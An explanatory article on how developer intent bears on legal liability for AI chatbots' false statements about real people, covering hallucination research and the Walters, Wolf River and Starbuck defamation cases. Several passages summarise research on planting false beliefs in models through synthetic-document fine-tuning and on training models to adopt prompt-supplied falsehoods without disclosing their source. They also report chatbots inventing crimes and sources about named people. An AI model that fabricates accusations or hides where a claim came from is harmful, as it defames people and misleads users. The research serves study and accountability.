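# Developer intent and accountability for what AI models say

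## What does it mean to say that a developer intended an output?

Developer intent, in the law and ethics of artificial intelligence, is what the company that trains a model (the developer) meant the model to produce. The question of intent arises because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce false or harmful statements about real people, and most legal systems treat a person who meant a harm differently from one who caused it by mistake. When a person makes such a statement, a court asks what the speaker knew and wanted when choosing the words. A model's developer rarely chooses the words itself; it builds the system that generates them, usually long before the user asks a question. A different company, the deployer, may have put the model into the product that the user sees.

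Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local shop owner, and the chatbot names the owner and falsely says they were convicted of fraud. This case could have four different histories. In the unforeseen error, the model made up the accusation, and nobody at the developer had heard of the owner or expected it. In the reported error, the model also made up the accusation, but the owner then sent the developer proof that it was false, and the developer did nothing. In the general slant, the developer deliberately trained the model to be hostile to a group the owner belongs to, without thinking of this owner, and the accusation resulted from that hostility. In the ordered statement, someone at the developer instructed the model to call the owner a convicted fraudster.

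The user reads the same words in each case, and the owner may lose the same customers. An output is "steered" if the developer deliberately caused the model to produce outputs of that kind, and an "accidental error" if the developer neither sought it nor knew it was coming. The ordered statement is plainly steered, and the unforeseen error is plainly accidental. The reported error began as an accident, but the developer knew to expect it once the owner's letter had arrived. Whether the general slant counts as steered depends on how broadly one describes the "kind" of output, because the developer wanted hostile remarks about the group but never asked for invented criminal records.

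### Where a developer can order a sentence

A developer's influence begins with data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers usually collect and clean text, pre-train a model on billions or trillions of examples, refine it through further training, and join it to other software before release. In pre-training the model learns to predict text, and the developer's choices at this stage mostly set tendencies. The developer can leave out gossip sites or include more court records, but nobody could tell from such a choice what the model will say about a particular shop owner.

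Fine-tuning, which further trains an already trained model to change how it behaves, gives the developer more control. In one common form, people compare the model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. Developers can also write their preferences down as principles and score answers against those. This training too sets a tendency, sometimes one that the developer would reject. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, so models learn to be agreeable even when that makes them less accurate.

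A developer can choose a general slant for a model and get specific outputs that it did not choose. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. One set held 200 economics answers with a free-market slant, written in dry academic prose with no mention of parties or politicians. The resulting model also moved rightward on criminal justice and the environment, and its score on a test of hard-right views, where 0 means no extreme content and 1 the most, rose from 0.09 to 0.28. A second model, trained on the same answers in a chattier tone, attributed most of a racial gap in IQ scores to genes, a claim that nobody had written into the training data. The extreme answers came in response to leading questions. The experiment also concerned opinions, so it remains an extrapolation to say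 that general hostility could lead a model to make up a conviction. Researchers still dispute why the effects of narrow training spread so widely, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes, and this makes it harder to say what a developer ought to have expected.

Fine-tuning can also plant a single chosen falsehood. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model treat 24 false claims as true, including one that a golfer refused to join a rival league in 2022. Their most successful method was to generate about 40,000 documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, written as if a claim were true, and to train the model on these together with ordinary web text. The model then used the claim in related tasks and usually held to it through several rounds of argument, except where the claim contradicted basic knowledge, such as the law of gravity.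 The method would probably work well for a false claim that an obscure shop owner was convicted of fraud, since that contradicts no basic knowledge.

A much easier route is to use the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. One line there is enough to produce the ordered statement. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes a stack of such instructions in which the developer sets baseline rules, the deployer adds its own for a particular product, and users may add preferences at the lowest priority. None of them necessarily sees everything the others wrote. Companies can change this text quickly, and xAI attributed a run of off-topic political answers from its chatbot Grok in May 2025 to an unauthorised edit to the system prompt.

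Even instructing a model to say something doesn't guarantee that it will. After reviewing 287 papers, Neumann and colleagues found contradictory claims about how reliably models follow system-level instructions. Slocum and colleagues also tried putting their falsehoods in a prompt, using the most persuasive of 20 versions. The model would use the false claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. A model may even reveal that a falsehood came from its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) observed that when an ordinary small model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from. They then trained the model on documents about some ten thousand false facts, each paired with a prompt stating the fact. On simple questions about new falsehoods, the share of answers that adopted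 the claim without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

Many products also fetch web pages or database entries and give them to the model along with the question. A developer that chooses which sources to search influences what the model tends to say, but one that inserts a false page about the shop owner comes close to ordering the accusation, since the model will mostly restate what the page contains. Filters check a model's inputs or outputs and block some of them, so a filter can stop the accusation but cannot produce it. After the error is reported, a developer that doesn't know where in the model the falsehood is stored may still be able to block answers that link this owner's name to fraud, at some risk of also blocking true statements about someone with the same name.

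### Why a model invents facts that nobody wanted

An unforeseen error can occur without a slant, an instruction or a false document to cause it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and the paper proves that pre-training would lead to errors even if every sentence in the training data were true.

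The proof compares two tasks. Take a mixture of statements, half valid and half erroneous, and use the probabilities that the model assigns to them to sort one sort from the other. The share of statements that end up in the wrong pile is the misclassification rate. Then:

error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training data, which is normally small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. That leaves the first term, which means that a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will generate false ones. No pattern links a name to a date, so the model can learn a birthday only if it appears in the training data, preferably more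 than once. If 20% of birthdays appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

A model is more likely to fabricate something about a subject that is rare in its training data, a finding that *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as well established. This puts a little-known shop owner at greater risk. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that a shop owner has no criminal record, so that fact may be missing from the data altogether.

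Later training teaches the model to admit ignorance to some extent. But Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to do well on those tests reward guessing. Training can also reinforce invented facts. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions with a common method that rewards the final answer and ignores the reasoning before it. When the reasoning contained an invented fact but the answer was right, the reward reinforced both. The models' recall of these inventions, measured with multiple-choice questions, rose by 4.83 points on average, against 0.17 for inventions that had not been rewarded. Retracting the invention later in the same reasoning made almost no difference. Deliberate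 training choices thus built in errors that no one sought, though the test does not measure how often these falsehoods would surface in ordinary conversation.

The output was "unforeseen" only in the narrow sense that nobody foresaw this sentence about this owner, though any developer today can foresee sentences like it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that fabrication is a foreseeable engineering risk with a calculable tipping point. The calculation uses a drastically simplified model, with a single working part where real systems have very many, and it would be rash to rely on it for predictions. But models have fabricated in public so often that the conclusion about foreseeability hardly depends on the calculation.

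### Mental states, and what they are about

American law has settled terms for degrees of blame, stated most clearly in criminal law. In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court case about violent felonies, the plurality opinion lists four mental states from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code* reproduces the opinion's definitions, which come from an influential model statute. A person acts with purpose when he "consciously desires" a result, and with knowledge when he is aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not he wants it. Recklessness is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence, as the Congressional Research Service's *Mens Rea* explains, is failure to perceive a substantial risk that a reasonable person would have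 perceived. Strict liability ranks below all four and applies regardless of the actor's state of mind; the Service gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects.

Civil law ranks mental states in a similar way, but its broader definition of intent causes confusion. In the *Model Penal Code*, the source of those definitions, "intentionally" means only "purposely". The law of torts, which covers civil wrongs such as defamation and negligence, also counts a result as intended if the actor knew that it was substantially certain to follow. A developer might therefore truthfully deny wanting an output and still have intended it under tort law.

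These words mean little until one says what the mental state is about. A developer can intend a sentence, a tendency, or only the release of a product. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that human intent runs in layers through the whole training process, and compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. Someone who makes a die with the same face on every side has chosen the result, while the maker of a fair die has chosen only the distribution of results, and Hilbert would grade responsibility by how specific the intent was. The comparison extends to a loaded die, whose maker wants sixes in general but has no view about the next throw. The developer in the general slant case is in a similar position, acting with purpose towards the tendency and perhaps with recklessness or negligence towards the sentence about the shop owner.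 Two people who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about whether the developer "intended the output" if they don't specify which of these they mean.

Even when a developer tells a model to make a particular statement, the developer may not know that it is false. An engineer who copies a mistaken newspaper report into a system prompt, for example, intends the words and believes them. Because the wrong in defamation lies in a false statement, a court may need to decide both whether the developer intended the statement and whether the developer knew it was false.

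The reported error fits knowledge better than purpose. If the accusation appears in one of every hundred answers about the owner, the chance that at least one user has received it after 500 such questions is above 99%. A developer that has read the complaint, knows these figures and leaves the model unchanged does not want the owner to suffer, but it knows that the falsehood is practically certain to reach somebody.

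The same arithmetic applies when the developer intended only to release the product. With hundreds of millions of users, the developer can be practically certain on the first day that the model will defame someone. Read literally, the definition of knowledge would then cover the launch of every popular chatbot. It would also make a car maker an intentional killer, because the company knows that some of its buyers will die in crashes. Lawyers have generally resisted that reading. The case of the reported error seems to differ because the developer knows whom the falsehood concerns.

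Developers sometimes publish the tendencies they intend their models to have. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes such a document and explains that a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature". The company commits to never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. It also acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the document, and that models can generalise in unintended ways. If an output conflicts with the published target, that is some evidence that the developer did not intend it, though a company that secretly wanted the output would publish the same target.

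A developer's intent is separate from anything the model wants or believes. When researchers write that a model "believes" or "intends" something, they are often using shorthand. Sutradhar and Roger state that by belief they mean only that the model behaves as if the fact were true. When Slocum and colleagues planted their false claims by fine-tuning, the model's internal activity often resembled its activity for true statements, even though the researchers knew the claims were false. If they had been a company defaming a shop owner, the model's apparent sincerity would have been no defence. A model might also generate reasoning about how to ruin the owner, but that would not prove that anyone at the developer wanted it to.

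### How an American civil case tests a claim about intent

What a ruling establishes about a developer's intent depends on the stage of the case. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, a federal case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint, which describes the injury and explains how the defendant caused it. State courts follow a similar process. The defendant often responds with a motion to dismiss. To decide the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the shop owner alleges that the developer ordered the accusation and the judge lets the case proceed, the court has not yet found that the allegation is true.

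The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. This stage is usually decisive for claims about intent, because the developer has the system prompts, training records and internal messages that could show whether it ordered the statement or the statement was an unforeseen error. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial based on the evidence gathered. A judge grants it only if no reasonable jury could decide the disputed facts the other way. Otherwise the case goes to trial, before a jury or a judge alone.

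At trial, the plaintiff must normally prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the defendant is responsible, meaning that this is more likely than not. Some civil claims require "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, and LawShelf's *Trials and Judgements* contrasts both with the criminal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In defamation cases, public figures must meet the higher civil standard to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private plaintiff, such as a shop owner, can often win by proving less.

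Many cases never get that far. Judges encourage the parties to settle, and they often do, typically without any finding about what the defendant meant. Evidence exchanged in discovery is not part of the trial record, according to U.S. Courts' guidance for journalists, who also have no right to attend depositions. The shop owner's lawyers could find the instruction to make the accusation and settle a week later, leaving the public with only the allegation in the complaint.

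## How does defamation law treat false statements that no one planned?

Defamation is the wrong of injuring someone's reputation with a false statement, and libel is its written form. Citing Georgia case law, *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) lists four things a libel plaintiff in the state must prove: a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, an unprivileged communication of it to a third party, fault amounting to at least negligence, and harm. For some statements, including a false charge of crime, the plaintiff need not prove a specific loss. Other states have similar requirements. A chatbot's false claim that a shop owner is a convicted fraudster is clearly defamatory, and it is published once a single user reads it, but fault is hard to prove when no one foresaw the error.

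For most of its history, defamation was a strict liability tort, as CALI's *Introduction to Defamation's Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* explains. The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which the Columbia Journalism Review identifies as the origin of the actual malice standard. An Alabama official had sued over errors in a civil rights advertisement. The Court feared that critics of government would keep quiet if any mistake could make them liable, so it required officials to prove actual malice. Later cases extended the rule to public figures, including people who count as public only for a particular controversy they have joined. To prove actual malice through recklessness, the plaintiff must show that the defendant was actually aware that the statement was probably false, and sloppy checking alone doesn't prove this.

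In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, the law professor Eugene Volokh writes that a private person, such as the shop owner, can recover for negligence when the falsehood involves a matter of public concern, but only for harm that the person can prove. On matters of private concern, the Constitution may even permit strict liability, although almost all states still require proof of negligence. When the subject is of public concern, a plaintiff must show actual malice to recover presumed damages, which require no proof of loss, or punitive damages, which punish the defendant. A developer that knew a statement was false may therefore owe far more than one that was merely careless about the same statement.

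### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American test of these rules against an AI developer began on 3 May 2023, when the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had just sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl sat on the foundation's board. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) reconstructs the conversation from the logs. Riehl first pasted in parts of the foundation's complaint and got an accurate summary. In a new conversation he pasted only a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT replied that it could not read documents on the internet. When he sent the link again, ChatGPT produced a summary that described embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. Riehl sent the link a third time and asked whether ChatGPT could read the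 document. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and an old friend of Riehl's. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT wrote one. According to Walters's brief, it also supplied the full text of a complaint in a nonexistent case, *Gottlieb v. Walters*.

Riehl had several warnings that ChatGPT's answers might be false. OpenAI's terms of use, which he accepted again that day when he bought a subscription, included a warning that output might not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". A similar warning appeared beneath the text box throughout the conversation. ChatGPT's later output included a statement that its knowledge ended in September 2021, long before the foundation sued. He knew from experience that it could give "flat-out fictional" answers, he had the real complaint, and as a board member he knew that Walters had never been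 treasurer. Even so, he searched online for embezzlement claims against Walters and called the foundation's head, who told him the story was made up. He testified, according to a footnote in OpenAI's brief, that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit in files closed to the public. Within about 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false, and he never published it.

Walters sued, and on 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County granted OpenAI summary judgment. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, identifies three independent grounds for the ruling: what the output meant, OpenAI's lack of fault under either standard, and the absence of recoverable damages.

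In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader could take it to describe actual facts about the plaintiff. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the order's conclusion that "a reasonable reader in Riehl's position" could not have read ChatGPT's output that way, given the warnings and the cutoff date. The words "in Riehl's position" matter a great deal because someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar shop owner has only the standard warning, without inside knowledge or an original document to compare.

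Goldman remarks that if warnings are enough to defeat a claim, lawsuits of this kind are finished. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models* that they are not enough, and that they cannot serve as contractual waivers because the shop owner never agreed to the terms of use. Walters's brief compares OpenAI to the neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but". Tedone expects the court's view of the reader to become harder to defend as people come to rely on AI at work and stop checking its answers. That seems right, and a company that sells a product for answering questions can't comfortably argue that no sensible customer believes the answers.

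On negligence, Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Walters did not rebut this.

Walters had to prove actual malice because Cason held that he was a public figure. His lawyers pointed out that OpenAI kept telling users that ChatGPT was unreliable, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he probably trusted its answers "the least of anybody on Earth". Their brief treats this as proof that OpenAI knew it was spreading falsehoods. The court disagreed, holding that OpenAI had to be aware of the probable falsity of "the specific challenged output itself", as quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025). Walters had no evidence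 that anyone at the company had any way of knowing that this output was probably false.

The court thus held that knowing about the tendency was not enough and that the developer had to know about the sentence itself. For most outputs this follows from the word "probable", because a developer who knows that a model is wrong in one answer out of ten still has reason to think that any given answer is true. The argument is weaker when the error rate is very high. Volokh reports in *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* that in many of his informal tests in 2023, most of the quotations that AI programs attributed to real people or sources were incorrect. A developer that knew of such an error rate and left the quotations in would have trouble denying that it was aware each one was probably false, even if no employee had read any of them.

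Damages were the simplest ground for the ruling. Walters conceded that the conversation had caused him no actual damages. He could not get punitive damages under Georgia law because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction, and he could not get presumed damages without showing actual malice. After the ruling, his lawyer told Law.com that they were considering their options, according to the ABA Journal.

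### When a known error rate amounts to negligence

Walters also argued more broadly that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it invented facts. Cason rejected this argument because it amounted to strict liability. Cason wrote that a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without being liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Negligence requires comparing the defendant's conduct with a reasonable person's, so showing that the defendant knew of a risk is not enough. Every newspaper editor knows that the paper will print some errors this year, but that knowledge alone does not make publishing it negligent.

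The court's reasoning is a sound answer to the argument Walters made, but it would not defeat a better one. Suppose a developer's tests show that its model invents a crime in 2% of answers about private persons, and that an automatic second check would cut the figure to 0.2% at little cost. A plaintiff who proves this, and that the developer omitted the check, is not asking for strict liability, because the developer could have avoided blame by including it. The figures would also help to prove causation, since a check that stops nine in ten false accusations would probably have stopped this one. If the check stopped only four in ten, omitting it might still be careless, but no single plaintiff could show from the rate alone that it would probably have stopped the accusation against them. The court's reasoning still holds in full for errors that remain after every sensible precaution.

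Others had suggested this approach before the ruling. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a legal clinic at New York University urged the judge to ask whether OpenAI could have used an alternative design that would have prevented the error. Volokh proposes, among other measures, that a program recheck its output whenever it seems to accuse someone of misconduct. He had seen ChatGPT mention plagiarism allegations against a law professor and then withdraw them when he asked for details, which suggests that a second check could catch some false claims before a user reads them. He also points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 discusses hate speech, harassment and other harms over about 100 pages but never mentions libel, defamation or reputation. A plaintiff could use such an omission as evidence that a developer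 never considered the risk. A plaintiff might also cite the finding by Kalai and colleagues that common tests reward models for guessing, since a developer that tunes its model to those tests has some control over how often it guesses.

OpenAI's expert argued the opposite, that a developer cannot feasibly monitor the accuracy of answers generated in seconds, and that any attempt to mediate them in real time would undercut the product's main benefit. Because Walters offered no expert of his own, the court did not have to choose between competing accounts of what was feasible. A case with experts on both sides would be harder. Volokh (2023) acknowledges in *Large Libel Models* that judges and jurors without technical training might have to decide which designs were practical, as they already do for cars and medicines.

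Another difficulty is choosing a standard for judging a developer's precautions. The court gave weight to testimony that OpenAI's efforts were "industry-leading". Goldman observes that a company of OpenAI's size largely sets the industry's standard, and that smaller rivals may struggle to match it. If courts look only at what developers normally do, they will miss an inexpensive precaution that all developers neglect.

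### A business that says it lost customers

Unlike Walters, Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, claims that readers believed a falsehood about it and took their business elsewhere. Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025) comes with a complaint about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places among its search results. According to the complaint, employees found a summary in September 2024 that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. There was no such lawsuit. In other searches, one summary dated the suit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third mentioned consent judgments and more than $300,000 returned to consumers.

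The first summary cited four web pages. According to the complaint, two of them described a real 2022 case against other solar companies and never mentioned Wolf River. The other two, a newspaper article and a customer review, did not report any suit by the attorney general against Wolf River. Google's search box also suggested the word "lawsuit" after the company's name.

According to the complaint, one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the report was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, Volokh considers the case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real economic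 loss. If a court agrees that the company is a private plaintiff, negligence could be enough to establish fault.

The claim also looks stronger on the points where Walters failed. A search summary with links to its sources gives an ordinary reader more reason to believe it than Riehl had after ChatGPT told him it couldn't open the document. An obvious candidate for a reasonable precaution is a program that checks whether each cited page contains the company's name. If the complaint is accurate, that check would have flagged two of the four pages. Google may have good answers, such as the number of correct summaries the check would suppress, but the case against it would still be a proper negligence claim.

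The complaint asserts, in its paragraph on where the case should be heard, that Google's acts "were intended to harm Wolf River". But its long account of the search results describes fabrication and doesn't show anyone at Google choosing the words. By contrast, the activist Robby Starbuck, in his suit against Google, accuses the company of engineering the falsehoods about him.

No court has ruled on the merits of Wolf River's allegations about the summaries in the proceedings that Volokh describes. Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026 because Google had missed the thirty-day deadline for moving it. That deadline started when Wolf River wrote to Google on 14 March 2025 stating its $24.7 million loss.

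Courts have had few other chances to develop the law. The Dallas Bar Association (2026) noted in March that the few cases filed so far had targeted OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Tedone, reviewing the law in July, mentions no American damages award or appellate ruling. Commentators therefore give *Walters* more weight than they normally would give a trial court's decision on unusual facts. Tedone doubts that Walters would have done better in England, where the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation and a single reader who disbelieved the statement is poor evidence of such harm. Wolf River's cancelled contracts, if proved, would be much better evidence.

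### How a complaint turns an accident into knowledge

Walters did not tell OpenAI about the error before suing, so his case leaves open whether a developer is liable for an error that has been reported to it. Volokh argues that liability for knowing falsehood should begin with notice. In his example, a chatbot invents a federal prosecution of a man called R.R. and supports it with fabricated quotations attributed to real publications. The developer could hardly have foreseen this when designing the model. R.R. then writes to the company, pointing out that the quotations appear in no database and that no record of a prosecution exists. Someone at the company now knows that the model is producing a particular falsehood about a particular person. The company can add the claim to a list and filter new outputs against it without changing the model. If it does not act fairly promptly and the model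 keeps repeating the claim, the company is acting with knowledge or recklessness.

The argument relies on established law about human publishers. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice against a newspaper whose staff had not listened to tapes that might have cleared the plaintiff. Bookshops don't write the books they sell, but they become liable once they know or have reason to know that one is defamatory. Volokh thinks an AI company should face at least as much liability as a bookshop, because it built the program that generates the statement and can do something to make the program less likely to repeat it.

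Notice can only help with later statements, however, because actual malice depends on what the defendant knew when it made the statement. The shop owner would have to show that the model repeated the accusation after the developer received the letter, which could be difficult because chatbot answers are private and vary between conversations. The day after Riehl's conversation, he and Walters each typed the exact same prompts into ChatGPT, and neither could reproduce the error. If the falsehood never appeared again, an earlier complaint from Walters would have achieved little. Wolf River is in a stronger position here because it alleges that similar summaries kept appearing, and its legal complaint told Google exactly what was wrong with them. But the wording changed between searches, so Google could dispute whether notice of one version amounted to knowledge of the next.

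Practitioners expect courts to accept some version of Volokh's argument. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* predicts that judges will probably treat a failure to act after notice as evidence of recklessness, and it advises companies to set up procedures for correcting false outputs quickly. The prediction is plausible, but *Walters* does not directly support it, because nobody in that case had given notice.

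One reply is that filters cannot block a falsehood perfectly. A filter that searches for "convicted of fraud" near the owner's name will miss "served time for swindling customers", and it may also block a harmless sentence about a fraud trial in which the owner was a witness. Volokh accepts that filters will make both kinds of mistake and asks only for reasonable steps. He would make the company prove that even these are impractical, and he finds it hard to believe that a firm whose model does well on a bar exam cannot detect a name next to an embezzlement claim. He also thinks that few users will try to evade the filter, and that those who do will have reason to distrust what they get. The James Madison Institute (2025) proposes a more cautious rule. A provider would be liable only if the claimant showed concrete harm and the provider failed to act within a reasonable time after adequate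 notice, allowing for scale and technical feasibility.

A more serious worry is that liability after notice will lead developers to remove true statements. A fraudster with a real conviction can send the same kind of letter as the shop owner, and the easiest response to both is to block the claim. The developer could be sued for leaving a false accusation in place but risks almost nothing by hiding a true one, since users rarely learn what a chatbot has left out. Volokh would not require a company to investigate genuine disputes, such as when a credible source made the allegation and its subject denies it. That exception protects the developer well enough when a court register or an attorney general's list of cases can settle the matter. It protects the developer less when a newspaper has reported misconduct that never reached a court, because the developer must then decide whether the dispute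 is genuine, and only a wrong decision to keep the statement is likely to cost it money.

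## What changes when a developer is accused of engineering the falsehood?

Robby Starbuck, an American activist known for opposing corporate diversity programmes, accuses Google of two wrongs over the same false statements. He says he told the company that its chatbots were generating false claims that he had committed crimes, and that it did nothing, which makes his case a version of the reported error. He also says Google built its models to damage people like him. In *Starbuck v. Google*, Judge Adams (2026) denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026, so both accusations can proceed to discovery in the Delaware Superior Court. Adams took the facts from Starbuck's complaint and wrote that she intended "no agreement with the truth of the matters asserted".

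### What Starbuck told Google, and when

The dispute began in December 2023 with Bard, Google's chatbot. According to the complaint in *Starbuck v. Google* (2025), Bard linked Starbuck to the white supremacist Richard Spencer, cited articles, videos and books that do not exist, and generated arguments for executing Starbuck. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google's corporate account, its chief executive and a chief scientist. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who had tested Bard early and knew two of its engineers, contacted him the same day, and he emailed her the details. In February 2024 he posted again and tagged a senior director at Bard, who then began following him on X. Two days later Sonnenberg wrote that she had tried to help and had resigned.

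By then Google had merged Bard into its newer chatbot, Gemini. The complaint is vague about the next 17 months. On 31 July and 12 August 2025 Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google, whose legal support team confirmed receipt. The 22 outputs he is suing over all came later, between 14 August and 17 October 2025, from Gemini and a related model called Gemma. They include claims that he had been accused of raping a minor, that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that he shot a man in the leg over a parking space. The models supported such claims with invented articles, some credited to real journalists. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

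When Starbuck sued for $15 million in October 2025, a Google spokesman said the issues mostly concerned "hallucinations in Bard that we addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. That doesn't fit the 22 outputs, which all date from 2025. On the earlier complaints, the statement both hurts and helps Google, because if it addressed the errors, it must have known about them but also acted on them.

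### An accusation that came from the chatbot

The evidence for deliberate engineering comes almost entirely from Gemini's own output. Its reply to a user on 9 September 2025 included the statement that it had "a specific and dangerous tendency to fabricate information" about Starbuck. Further output included claims that the cause was "a deliberate, engineered bias" against people with whom Google's executives disagree politically, and that 2,843,917 users had received falsehoods about him. Later output included the claim that the executives' motive was to silence a critic.

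Taken literally, the first explanation describes a general slant, with Starbuck as one of several targets. The alleged plan to silence him in particular is closer to a case of a developer ordering the model to make a specific statement. But the complaint's factual allegations don't name any employee who wrote an instruction or chose training data for either purpose.

It does offer one comparison, in which Bard generated arguments for putting Starbuck to death but refused to argue that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should die for offending people. Starbuck attributes the difference to political animus. A single pair of prompts is weak evidence for that, because Bard had already generated a false history of Starbuck as an extremist, and a famous politician's name might have triggered a safety filter.

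Google objected that Starbuck wants the court to believe a chatbot he describes as a habitual fabricator. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025), Eugene Volokh likewise calls Gemini's supposed admissions "red herrings" and doubts that they count even as evidence of the facts. The complaint itself gives good reason for doubt, because it alleges that Google's Bard falsely stated in 2023 that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to Starbuck.

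Adams let the accusation stand because a claim in Delaware survives a motion to dismiss if recovery is "reasonably conceivable". The state's courts treat this as close to merely possible, so it is easier to meet than the federal requirement that a claim be plausible. Adams reasoned that she could throw out Gemini's statements only by inferring that none of what the model said about Starbuck was true, and at this stage she had to draw inferences in his favour. She thought it possible that Google's AI could review its own design, know from this that Google had engineered it to defame him, and report the fact accurately. "Sensational as that theory may be", she would not disregard it before discovery.

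*Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) also uses the word for Starbuck's theory of malice. *Can AI Libel You?* (Volokh and Bambauer, 2026), a podcast recorded six days after the ruling, discusses how unusually permissive Delaware's pleading rules are. A federal judge could more easily have set the theory aside. Adams did not find that models can report on their own design, which is a question for evidence. She said the court could revisit the admission once discovery had shown how the user obtained it.

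### Two routes to actual malice

For the motion, both sides agreed that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must show actual malice. Even proof that the developer engineered a political bias might not be enough, because actual malice concerns knowledge of falsity rather than hostility. A developer that trained its model to be harsh about conservative activists, but expected it to stick to true criticisms, would have a motive without that knowledge. Courts do accept motive as circumstantial evidence of actual malice, along with an inherently improbable story or a refusal to acknowledge a suspected error. The engineering allegation would directly establish actual malice only if someone built the model to produce falsehoods or knew that it would.

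Volokh thinks the other route is more promising. He writes that it might be enough if Google's executives and lawyers actually knew of the false statements and the company continued to publish them. Adams also described how Starbuck could succeed on this route. The lawyers' letters might have identified the same 22 statements and reached the people who police the models' outputs, and those people might have done nothing when they could have acted. This is supposition, since neither side had given her the letters.

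Both letters predate all 22 outputs, which makes the supposition about the letters' contents awkward. They could have mentioned the shooting, for example, only if a Google model had made the same accusation earlier. They may instead have described similar fabrications, and then the case depends on how specific a warning has to be.

*Walters v. OpenAI* required awareness that the particular output was probably false, not just that ChatGPT made mistakes. Knowing that a model repeatedly invents crimes about one named man falls somewhere between the two. If Google's staff knew that nearly every criminal accusation their models made against Starbuck was fabricated, they had good reason to think the next one would be false too, whatever it alleged. They could also have used a narrow remedy, blocking criminal accusations attached to his name. If he has no criminal record, as he says, the block would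 have suppressed little that was true.

On this reading, the later outputs support a stronger case than the earlier ones. The first of the 22 appeared two days after the second letter, which is very little time to change a product. The shooting claim appeared more than nine weeks after that letter.

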